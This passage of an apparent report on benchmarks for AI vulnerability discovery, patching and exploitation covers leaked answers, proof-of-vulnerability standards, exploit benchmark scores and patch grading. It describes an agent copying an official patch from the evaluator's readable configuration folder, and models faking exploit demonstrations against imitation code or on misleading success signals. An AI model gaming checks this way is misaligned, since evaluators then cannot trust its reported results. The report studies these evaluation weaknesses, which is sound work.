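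| Model and agent | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench were very similar to the developers' own, against 11% for the models alone.

"Memorised" is too strong a word for this. The three researchers' checks show that DiffBLEU matches human judgements of which patches look alike, but they can't show why the patches look alike. If a program reads past the end of a buffer, the obvious repair is to check the length first, and two programmers working independently might well write nearly the same line in the same place. Outsiders can't check whether a particular fix was in the training data because the commercial developers keep that data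 private. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and present their figures as a warning about the risk.

The difference between agents and models alone doesn't establish whether the models recalled the fixes either. Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix. But agents also have better information and can test their work, so they should produce more correct repairs, and correct repairs of the same flaw tend to be similar. The rate for flaws that developers fixed after the models' training ended would show how much similarity to expect without recall. Until someone measures that, 25% is best read as a rough upper estimate of how often these agents copied a fix nearly as the developers wrote it. It wouldn't include cases where a model remembered the idea of a fix but wrote it differently.

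### Moving old flaws into newer code

For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues kept real flaws but changed the code around them. They reversed the developers' fix to get a change that puts the flaw back, then used bisection to find the newest version of the project that still accepted this change. At each step they tried a version in the middle of the remaining history, then continued in the newer half if it worked and the older half if it didn't. A version worked if the program compiled with the change, the old PoV caused the same sanitizer error, and the developers' fix still removed the error.

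A model could still repair the flaw by writing out the published fix, so the researchers also change the code where that fix would go to make sure it no longer fits. Automatic tools rename variables, restructure loops, swap the order of blocks and operands, and insert distracting code. Another tool makes a larger change, such as moving a condition into its own function. If a rewrite breaks the program, the researchers correct it by hand.

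The basic idea predates language-model agents. Magma, a 2020 benchmark for fuzzers, also put old bugs into newer code, though not to stop a model from recalling the answers.

Transplanting stops a model from succeeding by reciting a patch. It is less effective against a model that can recall the cause of the bug, for instance that a certain parser failed to check a length field, because the model can still identify the project and adapt the old fix to the new variable names.

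On PatchBench, the share of patches above the similarity threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Transplanting and rewriting may not explain the whole drop, because Shen and colleagues also chose harder flaws. They took only those where the developers' fix lies outside the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. Agents tend to patch functions on the stack anyway, as 64% of Codex's patches did on the SEC-bench tasks of this type. A patch in a different place from the developers' fix will score low whether or not the model has seen that fix, and about 40% of the patches on PatchBench scored zero for that reason.

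This matters a great deal to an evaluator who wants to use the transplant method for other tasks, though it has little bearing on whether agents are passing PatchBench by copying, which they evidently aren't. To show what the method contributes, someone would have to test the same agents on the same flaws before and after the transplant.

The results also suggest that recall wasn't the main reason for the high scores on SEC-bench, which passes a patch if the original PoV no longer works. By that test, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks, almost exactly its SEC-bench score, even though none of its PatchBench patches crossed the similarity threshold. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but a model that depended heavily on remembered fixes should have done noticeably worse on PatchBench. Many of the patches that passed this test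 failed stricter checks, which is a problem with the grading rather than a sign of recall.

### Answers the agent can look up

An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can find one during the test. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe several cases of this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, all from their runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One task concerned a Go package for the xz compression format, in which a crafted input could make a function read without limit. The agent ran with its default settings, with web search on. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, the last of which fetched the developers' fix. The agent then produced a patch that passed both the PoV and the developers' tests, and wrote that it had followed the published fix's approach.

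Another task, from the HTML-cleaning package bluemonday, was flawed because the researchers had left the project's full version history in place, and it contained the answer. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related bug. The agent searched the history for it, found a fix that made the same change the new bug required, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues stress that the agent did nothing underhand, since a human developer would have done the same.

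A third agent could read the folder where the evaluation software kept its files. While working on a bug in PHP, it opened a configuration file there, saw where to find the official patch, and made identical edits.

Le and colleagues recreated the conditions for the bluemonday and PHP cases, so these incidents are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. They put the rate for the readable answer folder at about 5% of cases in a full run, which is enough to reverse the order of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

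The conditions themselves are common. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and data sets and found that six supply the complete version history, including later fixes. PatchAgent, another of the 13, removes the history from one copy of the code but leaves it in the copy the agent reads. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level. Switching off an agent's search tool isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can still download pages.

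SEC-bench is one of the six, and it also allows outgoing connections, so some of the 25% may come from agents that looked up the fix. This would also help explain why agents scored so much higher than models alone, which had no project history to search. Shen and colleagues switched off web search and browsing for their own benchmark. Anyone who transplants a flaw into a newer version of a project also has to deal with the project's history, because the full history contains the original fix.

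These leaks are much easier to close than those from a model's memory. Le and colleagues replace the version history with one that contains only the faulty version, keep the answers in a container that the agent can't reach, and disable the web tools. AIxCC prevented these leaks by limiting network access and using new flaws, which had no published fixes to find.

Le and colleagues also doubt that recall explains most of their results. The models they tested often stopped the crash but failed the tests that the developers had added with their fix. A model that had reproduced the fix from memory should have passed those tests too. The models could still have relied on recall in a minority of tasks.

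### What the remedies cost

Flaws written by hand protect against both recall and lookup, but Shen and colleagues call the approach very expensive and doubt that it can extend to a wide range of projects. The protection also weakens once the flaws are public. A March 2026 study by Team Atlanta, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that general-purpose coding agents with the best current models do well at repairing the flaws from the competition's final. The challenges had been public for months by then, so a high score on them no longer rules out recall, though better models may fully explain the result.

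Transplanting yields more tasks for the effort. PatchBench has 213, about five times the number of C flaws in the AIxCC final. People still had to fix broken rewrites, check that each official patch removed the cause of the flaw, and prepare a correct patch for comparison. They also had to drop flaws that could not be transplanted into any newer version of the project. PatchBench is public too, and the paper expects that developers may train on it. It says researchers can keep applying the method to newly discovered flaws, which is more practical than commissioning a new set by hand.

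An evaluator can instead keep the tasks private and reuse them. This adds little to the cost of making them, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are fair or repeat the test. Le and colleagues could find the faults in 13 benchmarks and data sets only because other researchers had made their work available. The tasks also aren't fully private when the model is commercial, because the evaluator normally has to send the code to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to train on it. AIxCC had to keep its tasks secret only until its scored round opened, which is far easier than protecting a set of tasks for years.

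Zero-days are the most convincing evidence that a system isn't repeating a memorized answer, because no answer is known beforehand. But every zero-day makes work for people outside the test. After the AIxCC final, Kudu Dynamics had to work with Ada Logics and OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software, to report the flaws to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues left the details out of their study because some of the flaws were still unrepaired. Evaluators can't show this evidence until the maintainers have released a fix, and from then on the flaw is public and later models may have been trained on it.

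## Proving that a vulnerability is real

No answer key lists zero-days, so evaluators need another way to tell a real flaw from a mistaken report. In both DARPA contests, a system had to supply a proof of vulnerability (PoV) to get credit for finding a flaw, whether planted or natural. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* calls PoVs the foundation of AIxCC's scoring system.

### Why neither contest accepted a written claim

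Price and colleagues explain that the number of submissions alone made scoring by hand impossible, so the CGC organisers ruled out "expert judgment" of any kind. The organisers also wanted competitors to be free to look for flaws however they liked. The referee could confirm a flaw by replaying the attack, without knowing how the competitor had found it.

An AIxCC submission contained just as little. According to DARPA, it named the challenge, a harness and the build options, such as which sanitizer to use, and supplied the input bytes. A system could also write its own report describing a flaw, but the report earned no points. People could review submissions after the round, but they couldn't award discovery points for a flaw that no PoV had demonstrated. Even when the organisers asked systems to judge whether SARIF reports were correct, they had PoVs for the correct ones, which they did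 not share.

Language models make this rule more important, because they can write demonstrations that look convincing but prove nothing. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes several. In some, the model wrote a small imitation of the vulnerable code and attacked that instead of the real project. In others, the demonstration reported success because a certain file existed, although the software had created that file in normal operation. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) warns of the same weakness in reproductions of known flaws. People can easily overstate what a reproduction confirms if the only evidence is its own success message and nobody has tried it on the repaired version.

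Under this rule, however, a system that identified the exact faulty line in curl but couldn't get an input through the encryption in front of it would have earned no discovery points. That is reasonable in a test of attacking ability, since an attacker needs an input that works, but less reasonable in a test of defence, because a maintainer can often repair a flaw from a good description.

### The three standards of proof

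In the CGC qualifying event, a PoV was any input that crashed the program with either a segmentation violation, which occurs when a program touches memory it isn't allowed to use, or an illegal instruction fault, which occurs when the processor encounters an instruction it can't execute. In a real attack, such a crash would knock a service offline. Some crashes are also the first step towards taking over a machine, but the standard didn't distinguish these from the rest.

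The organisers set a stricter standard for the final, where a proof of vulnerability (PoV) had to be a program that communicated with its target over the network. It could succeed in two ways.

The first was a controlled crash, in which the target had to crash with particular values in two of the processor's registers, small storage slots inside the chip. One was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other was a general-purpose register. The PoV and the referee negotiated the values beforehand, so an accidental crash would almost never match. The crash stood for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine, because anyone who can set the instruction pointer has some control over what the program does next.

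The second was a memory disclosure. The organisers gave each program a page of memory filled with pseudorandom data that changed every time the program started, and the PoV had to obtain four consecutive bytes from it. This represented stealing a secret such as a password or an encryption key, as Heartbleed allowed.

Both standards left out part of an attacker's work. A PoV could score with a controlled crash, without running any code. The secret page was always at the same address, while a real attacker may first have to find the valuable data. The targets were also small programs on DECREE, with no files to steal and no other software to move on to. PoVs that met the standards could still be used for real attacks. Price and colleagues report that one team's PoVs, after scoring, ran code that kept the victim's processor busy, apparently to slow down the rival's other services.

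A four-byte secret was also short enough to guess. One team fired PoVs that guessed at random, and one guess was right. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, but a system could fire up to ten PoVs per round at each service of each rival. One lucky hit hardly matters in a contest with 96 rounds, but in a risk evaluation a single success might decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the evaluator should repeat the check with a new secret.

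In AIxCC, a PoV was a set of bytes that reliably crashed the program when fed through one of the supplied harnesses. The semifinal required a sanitizer to cause the crash, but in the final any reproducible crash counted. The fault had to be in the project's own code, not just in the harness.

This is roughly the evidence that a maintainer gets from OSS-Fuzz, which suits a contest about helping maintainers. As an attack, it usually just makes one component fail. Some Java flaws were closer to a real attack, because a sanitizer for command injection reports an error when an outsider's text reaches the point where the program runs commands. But the standard didn't require a competitor to show that an outsider could deliver the bytes to the software as people use it. It also excluded flaws that neither crash a program nor set off a sanitizer, such as a missing permission check. In *CWE-bench*,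 Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize security benchmarks that cover only memory errors in C and C++ for leaving access control, authentication and logic untested.

### From a crash to an exploit

AIxCC therefore measured discovery but not exploitation. CGC's final came closer to measuring exploitation, but it used simplified programs. Neither contest tested what a system could do to real, defended software, so even their combined results don't show this. Two benchmarks from May 2026 do test exploitation of such software.

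*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where AIxCC stopped. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of a flaw and a PoV that triggers it, and must use them to execute unauthorised code. To prove it has succeeded, it submits a secret value that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the flaw it was given. Each task is scored pass or fail, with no partial credit.

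With two hours per task and the standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, passed 157 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 120 and GPT-5.4 passed 54, while no other model passed more than 15. The best agent started with a PoV for every flaw but turned only 17% of the flaws into exploits. Some of the rest may be impossible to exploit, since Wang and colleagues don't know of an exploit for every task. All their runs together, including some of six hours, solved 239 tasks.

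They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences turned on, such as placing a program's code and data at random locations in memory. Mythos Preview still passed 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 21.

A crash can also make a flaw look less serious than it is. The PoV for one V8 flaw crashed only a debugging build and caused a harmless error in the normal build. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution, though not with the defences on. A referee who ran the PoV only on the normal build would have concluded there was nothing to report.

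*ExploitBench* gives credit for partial progress. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that existing benchmarks treat a crash as a successful exploit and so can't show where a model gets stuck. They gave agents 41 known V8 flaws, each with the developers' repair, and defined 16 capabilities in five tiers. V8's defences stayed on, including its sandbox, which is meant to confine damage to one region of memory. Each agent had three runs of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The table covers three of the nine models and shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each step in at least one run. The last two rows belong to the same tier.

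| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code that the developers repaired | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Get information about memory outside the sandbox, or access to it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

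A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have shown Mythos Preview only modestly ahead of GPT-5.5, by 37 to 27. At the top step the result was 18 to 0, although GPT-5.5 did achieve code execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators to verify. It also found that all the models could reach or trigger the flaws but far fewer got further. According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, so they could have hidden a large gap in exploit-writing ability.

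The choice of defences matters as much as the choice of steps. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only 38 to 27 with the defences off, but by 17 to 3 with them on, which is much closer to the ExploitBench result. Reporting only the first comparison would make the two models look far more alike than they are against a browser in normal use.

For the upper steps, Lee and Brumley, like the CGC final, require the agent to produce an effect that depends on a value it couldn't have known in advance. They choose new random values for each of three rounds and give credit only if the submission works in all three. This rules out lucky guesses, but they acknowledge that it also gives too little credit to exploits that work only some of the time. Such an exploit may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so a risk evaluator should record unreliable successes separately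 instead of discarding them.

OpenAI soon reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, in *GPT-6 Astra*. Under the benchmark's count of capabilities, a perfect score requires code execution, the top step, on every flaw, so ExploitBench is now saturated. Lower scores may understate what agents can do, since Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that agents earned higher grades when made to continue after they had given up.

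Neither benchmark tests discovery, because the agent is told about the flaw at the start. A model could do well on both and still be poor at finding new flaws, which is the skill AIxCC measured.

### Making the same crash happen again

A PoV is useful as proof only if the referee gets the same result as the competitor. Price and colleagues wanted a repeated round of CGC to give exactly the same scores. They used an operating system with few sources of variation and supplied all the random numbers in the game from a generator with a known starting value, so they could reproduce those too.

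Competitors still couldn't assume that their own computers behaved like the referee's. One CGC team put a decoy flaw into most of its repaired programs. The flaw was easy to find and exploit with common analysis tools, but no input could reach it on the contest hardware, which handled one processor instruction differently. Several rivals attacked it with PoVs and failed. If the referee had accepted demonstrations from competitors' own machines, those attacks would have counted as successes.

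In AIxCC, some systems discarded valid proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) because they ran them fewer times than the organisers did. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in systemd that crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have detected the crash. Systems that ran the input only once missed the crash and didn't submit the PoV.

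The choice of sanitizer caused a similar failure. A flaw planted in dav1d, a video decoder, made a calculation produce a number too large for its type. The sanitizer for memory errors doesn't check for this, so a system had to build the program with one that checks for undefined behaviour. Only Trail of Bits' system did so successfully, although the ordinary fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran afterwards could find the flaw.

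An evaluator can avoid most such failures by letting the agent use the referee's own check. ExploitBench does this, and its check shows only which steps have succeeded, so the agent can't learn the answers from it. AIxCC competitors could ask whether a submission had passed, but any submission that the referee couldn't reproduce lowered their accuracy, which penalized trial and error.

### Telling one flaw from another

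Many different inputs can trigger the same flaw, so a referee that counts crashes will count some flaws many times. One AIxCC system, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

DARPA treated two PoVs as duplicates if they triggered the same underlying flaw, and used several methods to decide. One compared details of the crashes, such as where in the code they happened. Another used the patches the organisers had written for the planted flaws, since PoVs that stop working after the same patch probably depend on the same flaw. The organisers did the final grouping after the round, when they had the PoVs from all seven systems as well as their own.

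Under earlier rules, duplicate PoVs counted against a team's accuracy. In the final they did not, as long as the crash was reproducible. The organisers used all the PoVs for one flaw, which they called variant PoVs, to test every team's patches. But only the last PoV for a flaw earned points, and points fell with time, so a late duplicate replaced an earlier PoV that was worth more. Teams therefore still tried to remove duplicates before submitting.

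The crashes from five copies of one mistake in shadowsocks all came from the same function and differed only in their line numbers. Systems that grouped crashes by function, or by general similarity, mistook them for one flaw and withheld PoVs for the other four. It is debatable whether these were five flaws, since a maintainer might well fix them all in one change and call them one bug. An evaluator has to decide how to count such cases before the test and tell the competitors, because the decision changes both the number of flaws and the success rate.

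The PDFBox harness with six flaws posed a harder problem. Four of them made the program hang, and hangs are hard to tell apart because they leave much less evidence of where the fault is than memory errors do. Systems also had to get past a shallow flaw that hid the deeper ones. A human tester would repair that flaw, at least temporarily, and carry on, but according to Zhang and colleagues, no system attempted this, given the complexity and risk. To test whether a model can find the deeper flaws, an evaluator could put them in separate copies of the program.

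AIxCC could accept any real crash in the project, but a benchmark that asks for a particular known flaw has to check that the agent triggered that one. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws, runs the PoV on the program before and after the developers' repair. The PoV passes if it crashes the older version but not the repaired one.

*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) shows how both simpler and stricter checks can fail. A check that tested only the vulnerable version would have accepted a V8 PoV that caused the wrong kind of failure, one that also occurred in the repaired version. In the Linux kernel, the before-and-after check rejected a valid PoV because the repaired version still contained a related bug that the same input triggered. The benchmark therefore also tests the latest version of the software and uses a language model to weigh the three results.

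The task itself can also be wrong. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, compared the materials for every CyberGym task and found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 110 tasks, the description and the repair both pointed to a different defect from the one in the reference crash report. An agent could follow the description correctly in such a task and still produce a crash unrelated to the reference.

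ExploitGym uses an AI judge for the same reason. Mythos Preview captured the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the judge found that many of these exploits used a different flaw from the one supplied. Excluding those exploits left 157 tasks for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. When Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 exploits, the judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed every time, while the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Because only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs, the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

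The larger numbers may be more relevant to someone assessing risk. An attacker doesn't care which flaw gives them access, and an agent that gives up on the supplied flaw and finds a better one has shown an additional skill. The smaller numbers are better for comparing models on equal tasks or for telling a maintainer how serious a particular flaw is.

### What competitors learned from the harness

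The AIxCC harnesses allowed automatic replay of PoVs, but they also spared competitors some work. A harness shows which part of a project handles outside data, how to call it and often what format it expects. It also narrows the search to the code it can reach. How much this helps depends on the project. The 24 repositories had 301 harnesses in total, but shadowsocks and dav1d had one each and the network tool nDPI had 55.

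An attacker who studies an unfamiliar product has to work all this out, and also has to reach the vulnerable function through the finished program, which may reject the dangerous input long before it gets there. ExploitBench avoids this difference by making agents attack V8 through the kinds of code that a hostile web page could contain. A maintainer whose project is in OSS-Fuzz already has the harnesses, though, so supplying them doesn't make a test of defence unrealistic.

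AIxCC included five unscored challenges without a harness, based on OpenSSL, the FreeRTOS kernel, lwIP, jt808 and sms4j. Taking part was voluntary, and the systems could submit whatever they produced through a separate channel. These challenges never ran alongside scored ones and had no budget of their own.

Challenges that required competitors to write their own harnesses would have been hard to score, because the referee would have had to decide whether a crash came from the project or from a harness that called the project's code in a way no real program would. A model could also put the flaw in the harness, much like the imitations that *PoC-Gym* describes. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling unfamiliar build systems among the abilities a future contest should test.

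## Judging whether a patch is good

Grading a patch requires checking both that attacks no longer work and that the program still does its job. A program that does nothing would pass the first check, and the original, flawed program would pass the second. If a PoV still works, the patch has failed, and if a functional test fails, the patch has broken something. Passing both checks can't prove that the patch is good, because another input may still reach the same flaw and the patch may have broken features that weren't tested.

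### How CGC graded a repair

Price and colleagues explain that in CGC, the referee ran functional tests on each replacement program and compared the number it passed with the number the original passed. The score fell disproportionately as failures increased, so breaking even a few features lowered it substantially.

The organisers also measured performance, because many security products have found few users after slowing programs down. For the qualifying event, they used the largest of three figures: the increase in memory use, the increase in processor time, and a quarter of the increase in file size. A figure of up to 10% carried no penalty, while one of 100% or more reduced the score for that program to zero. A patch could therefore make the file 40% larger without penalty. For the final, the organisers lowered the penalty-free limit to 5%, in line with an existing industry requirement.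 They also measured elapsed time, since teams could now put a filter in front of a program to block suspicious traffic. The organisers counted only the worse of the function and performance results, so a fast program couldn't make up for missing features.

In the qualifying event, the referee tested security by attacking each replacement program with the challenge authors' reference PoVs and with competitors' PoVs. A patch earned nothing unless it stopped at least one reference PoV, and it earned a bonus if it stopped every PoV that competitors had submitted for that program. The organisers made the score depend mainly on the reference PoVs because the qualifier was online and open to many teams. If competitors' PoVs had decided the score, a dishonest team could have registered several fake teams, had them submit PoVs it already knew how to stop, and collected credit for security it hadn't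 provided.

The organisers dropped the reference PoVs for the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, and thought these PoVs would rarely work after the first round. A program now counted as secure unless a rival broke it. Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, so an unrepaired program that nobody managed to attack often got the same security score as a perfect repair. Price and colleagues later wrote that reference PoVs might have given teams more reason to patch and shown more of what their systems could do.

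Rivals could also study each other's patches, which the organisers hoped would expose any new flaws. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team had accidentally introduced. This is weak evidence that the patches were free of new flaws, since the same competitors had failed to break most of the original programs, all of which contained known flaws.

### How teams got around the performance limits

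The organisers preferred targeted repairs that corrected the mistake in the code to general defences such as control-flow integrity, which checks that a running program jumps only to places it is supposed to. A general defence can block many attacks without anyone having found the flaw, but it usually uses extra memory and processor time. The organisers set performance limits partly to discourage such defences.

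The CGC programs were so small that these limits could also penalise a good repair. Some used only a few pages of memory, the fixed-size blocks an operating system allocates, so one extra page could reduce the score to zero. Short-running programs had the same problem with processor time. The organisers therefore padded every program with a PDF file and a routine that calculated its checksum, so that small additions would also be small in percentage terms.

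No program needed the PDF or the checksum to do its job. During the testing phase before the final, teams could discover that deleting them freed space and time to use for general defences, with little or no loss of score. Many replacement programs in the final used considerably fewer resources than the originals. Price and colleagues concluded that performance limits alone can't enforce targeted repairs on small programs. Such limits compare total resource use, so they can't distinguish a repair that adds little overhead from one that adds more but is offset by savings elsewhere.

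The organisers also withheld some details of the measurements to stop teams from gaming them. They let teams submit trial versions and see the scores, but didn't say that they counted the processor cycles a program used in its own code. Some teams drew the wrong conclusions about what the organisers were measuring. Elapsed time was also a problem because small variations in scheduling or network traffic greatly affected short runs. Most teams avoided network filters altogether, and some told the organisers that they couldn't predict the penalty.

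AIxCC had no such limits. DARPA considered recognising patches that barely slowed a program down, but this would not have affected scores. Since the AIxCC projects were mostly large, adding a small check to one function would have made little measurable difference to their speed anyway.

### What an AIxCC patch had to withstand

An AIxCC patch was a list of changes to a project's C or Java source code. The referee first applied it to the challenge code, which for a delta scan already included the code change under review. The referee then built the project with the relevant harness and ran all available functional tests, which could include the project's public tests and new ones from the organisers. It tested each patch separately, so one patch could not rely on another.

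A patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests earned no points, but it did not lower the team's accuracy, because competitors could not always run those tests themselves. DARPA compared this to ordinary development, where programmers often revise a change after it fails automated tests.

After the deadline, the referee tested the remaining patches against the variant PoVs. A patch counted as repairing a flaw only if it stopped every PoV for that flaw, including those from rival teams and the challenge authors. In the semifinal, each patch was tested against only one PoV.

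DARPA's guide explains the rule with an example in which four teams submit seven PoVs and the authors supply three. The organisers sort these ten PoVs by the flaw they trigger:

| Flaw | PoVs a patch must stop | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Vuln-1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1, CA-1 | Teams A, B and D, and the authors |
| Vuln-2 | A-2, CA-2 | Team A and the authors |
| Vuln-3 | D-2, CA-3 | Team D and the authors |
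| Vuln-4 | C-1 | Team C |

Suppose team A writes a patch for Vuln-2 and tests it against its own PoV, A-2. If the patch stops A-2 but the program still crashes on the authors' CA-2, team A gets no credit for repairing Vuln-2. Team B could get that credit without finding the flaw, as long as its patch stops both A-2 and CA-2.

This test is stricter when more PoVs exist. A patch for Vuln-1 has to stop five, whereas a patch for Vuln-4 has to stop only C-1 and could pass by blocking little more than that one input. Vuln-4 has no author-supplied PoV, as would be the case for a zero-day that only one team found. Patches for hard-to-find flaws are therefore tested less thoroughly than patches for flaws that many teams find.

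A patch can stop every PoV and still be useless. DARPA called such patches "Superman defenses" and prohibited them. For example, a double free occurs when a program releases the same block of memory twice, which may corrupt its records of what memory is in use. Deleting every call that frees memory would certainly prevent this, and the program would probably still pass a short functional test, but it would never release any memory and could eventually run out.

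The rules also barred patches that changed the harness or the functional tests. A patch could not start a separate process to contain the flaw or prevent the sanitizer from detecting a crash. In Java, it could not add or alter a security manager, the component that restricts what a program may do. The organisers could reject a patch for breaking these rules, but the basic automated steps would miss many violations, so DARPA planned further reviews of the patches after the round.

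### What people found in patches that had passed

To measure how much the automatic checks miss, Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code and Team Atlanta's MultiRetrieval. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and received a working PoV and the sanitizer's output for each flaw. The researchers ran each agent three times per flaw. They checked automatically whether the patched project built, withstood the PoV and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that passed.

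The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 results (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). These totals appear to count flaws rather than patches, because the remaining 33 and 31 are the flaws each agent repaired correctly in at least one run. If so, the error rate for a single patch could be higher. The description mentions only the PoVs that the researchers supplied, though, so AIxCC's full set of variants might have caught some of the incomplete repairs.

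Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. In several Java challenges, a crafted file sent the program into an endless loop, and the agents capped the number of iterations without correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. The program no longer hung on the PoV, but a large legitimate file might now hit the cap.

Other patches addressed the right problem but fixed only part of it. In PDFBox, an agent made the XML parser safer but left out one critical security setting. Some patches changed what the program did. One for the image library libavif gave pixels at the edge of a picture the wrong colours, because the colour conversion there depends on neighbouring pixels. A patch for shadowsocks introduced a new bug with an extra `break` statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable. The remaining errors came from not knowing the subject well enough. In Wireshark,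 for example, patches used the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can falsify, instead of the length the program had verified.

An ordinary test suite could miss any of these. Few developers write a test for the colours at the edge of an image until a bug has affected them.

The contest also produced a patch accuracy figure for each finalist, ranging from 23% to 100%. The numbers of accurate patches below are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

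| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

These percentages are a poor guide to patch quality. When a team submitted several patches for the same flaw, the organisers normally credited one and counted the rest as inaccurate, even if they were equally good. Theori had one more accurate patch than Trail of Bits, but the percentage of its patches counted as accurate was less than half as large. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the inaccurate patches from Theori and FuzzingBrain to bursts of submissions on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The percentages also leave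 out patches that built but failed the functional tests, which makes a system with many such failures look better than it was.

Some of the counts are also small. A system whose patches were right 80% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of getting 11 out of 11. Shellphish filtered its patches strictly, fuzzing each patched program for five minutes before submission, but Zhang and colleagues attribute its perfect record partly to which challenges it happened to patch.

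Shen and colleagues say that 16% of Team Atlanta's patches passed automatic validation but were semantically wrong, meaning that they didn't properly remove the flaw or preserve the program's intended behavior. That figure seems to come from subtracting 83.8% from 100%. The remainder can include surplus patches and patches that failed the automatic checks, so it doesn't measure semantic errors.

The systems did produce correct repairs in 16 cases where the simpler agents had failed, including several where the agents' patches were incomplete or changed the program's behaviour. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model criticise failed attempts. Each system combined these techniques with many others, so we can't tell from the contest how much any one of them helped.

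### What happens when one PoV becomes many

Zhang and colleagues tested agents that used an older model. PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark from Shen and colleagues, shows that newer models are far better at stopping a given PoV but still often leave the flaw in place.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. The compiler is meant to pass a function call's arguments separately if there are up to 14, and to pack them into an array if there are 15 or more. Because of a counting mistake, it failed to pack the arguments of certain calls that had 15. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

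The sanitizer reported a crash in the virtual machine, but the mistake was in the compiler. The developers corrected the count. An agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array, which was enough to stop the PoV. A similar operation on arrays rather than strings could still crash the program. If the first argument was an array, the new check passed, the virtual machine treated that array's contents as the full list of arguments, and the program produced a wrong answer without warning.

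To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues generate more inputs for each task. They run a directed fuzzer on the vulnerable program for ten minutes. It starts from the original PoV and follows the same path through the code before branching off. They run an ordinary fuzzer for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the program. Inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not a correctly repaired one become additional PoVs. The directed fuzzer contributed a median of 33 of these per flaw, compared with 4 from the ordinary one. Inputs that crash neither version serve as examples of normal use.

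A patch must stop every PoV without causing a sanitizer error on any normal input. Its output on normal inputs must also match that of the reference patch, the researchers' own correct repair. Finally, it must pass every project test that the reference patch passes. The researchers compare patches with a repaired program instead of the original because a correct repair sometimes has to change the program's behaviour, as it did in mruby.

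The table shows results for seven of the 11 agents as percentages of the 213 tasks. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, Atlantis is Team Atlanta's AIxCC system, and RoboDuck is Theori's.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoV | Stopped all PoVs | Preserved behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
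| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
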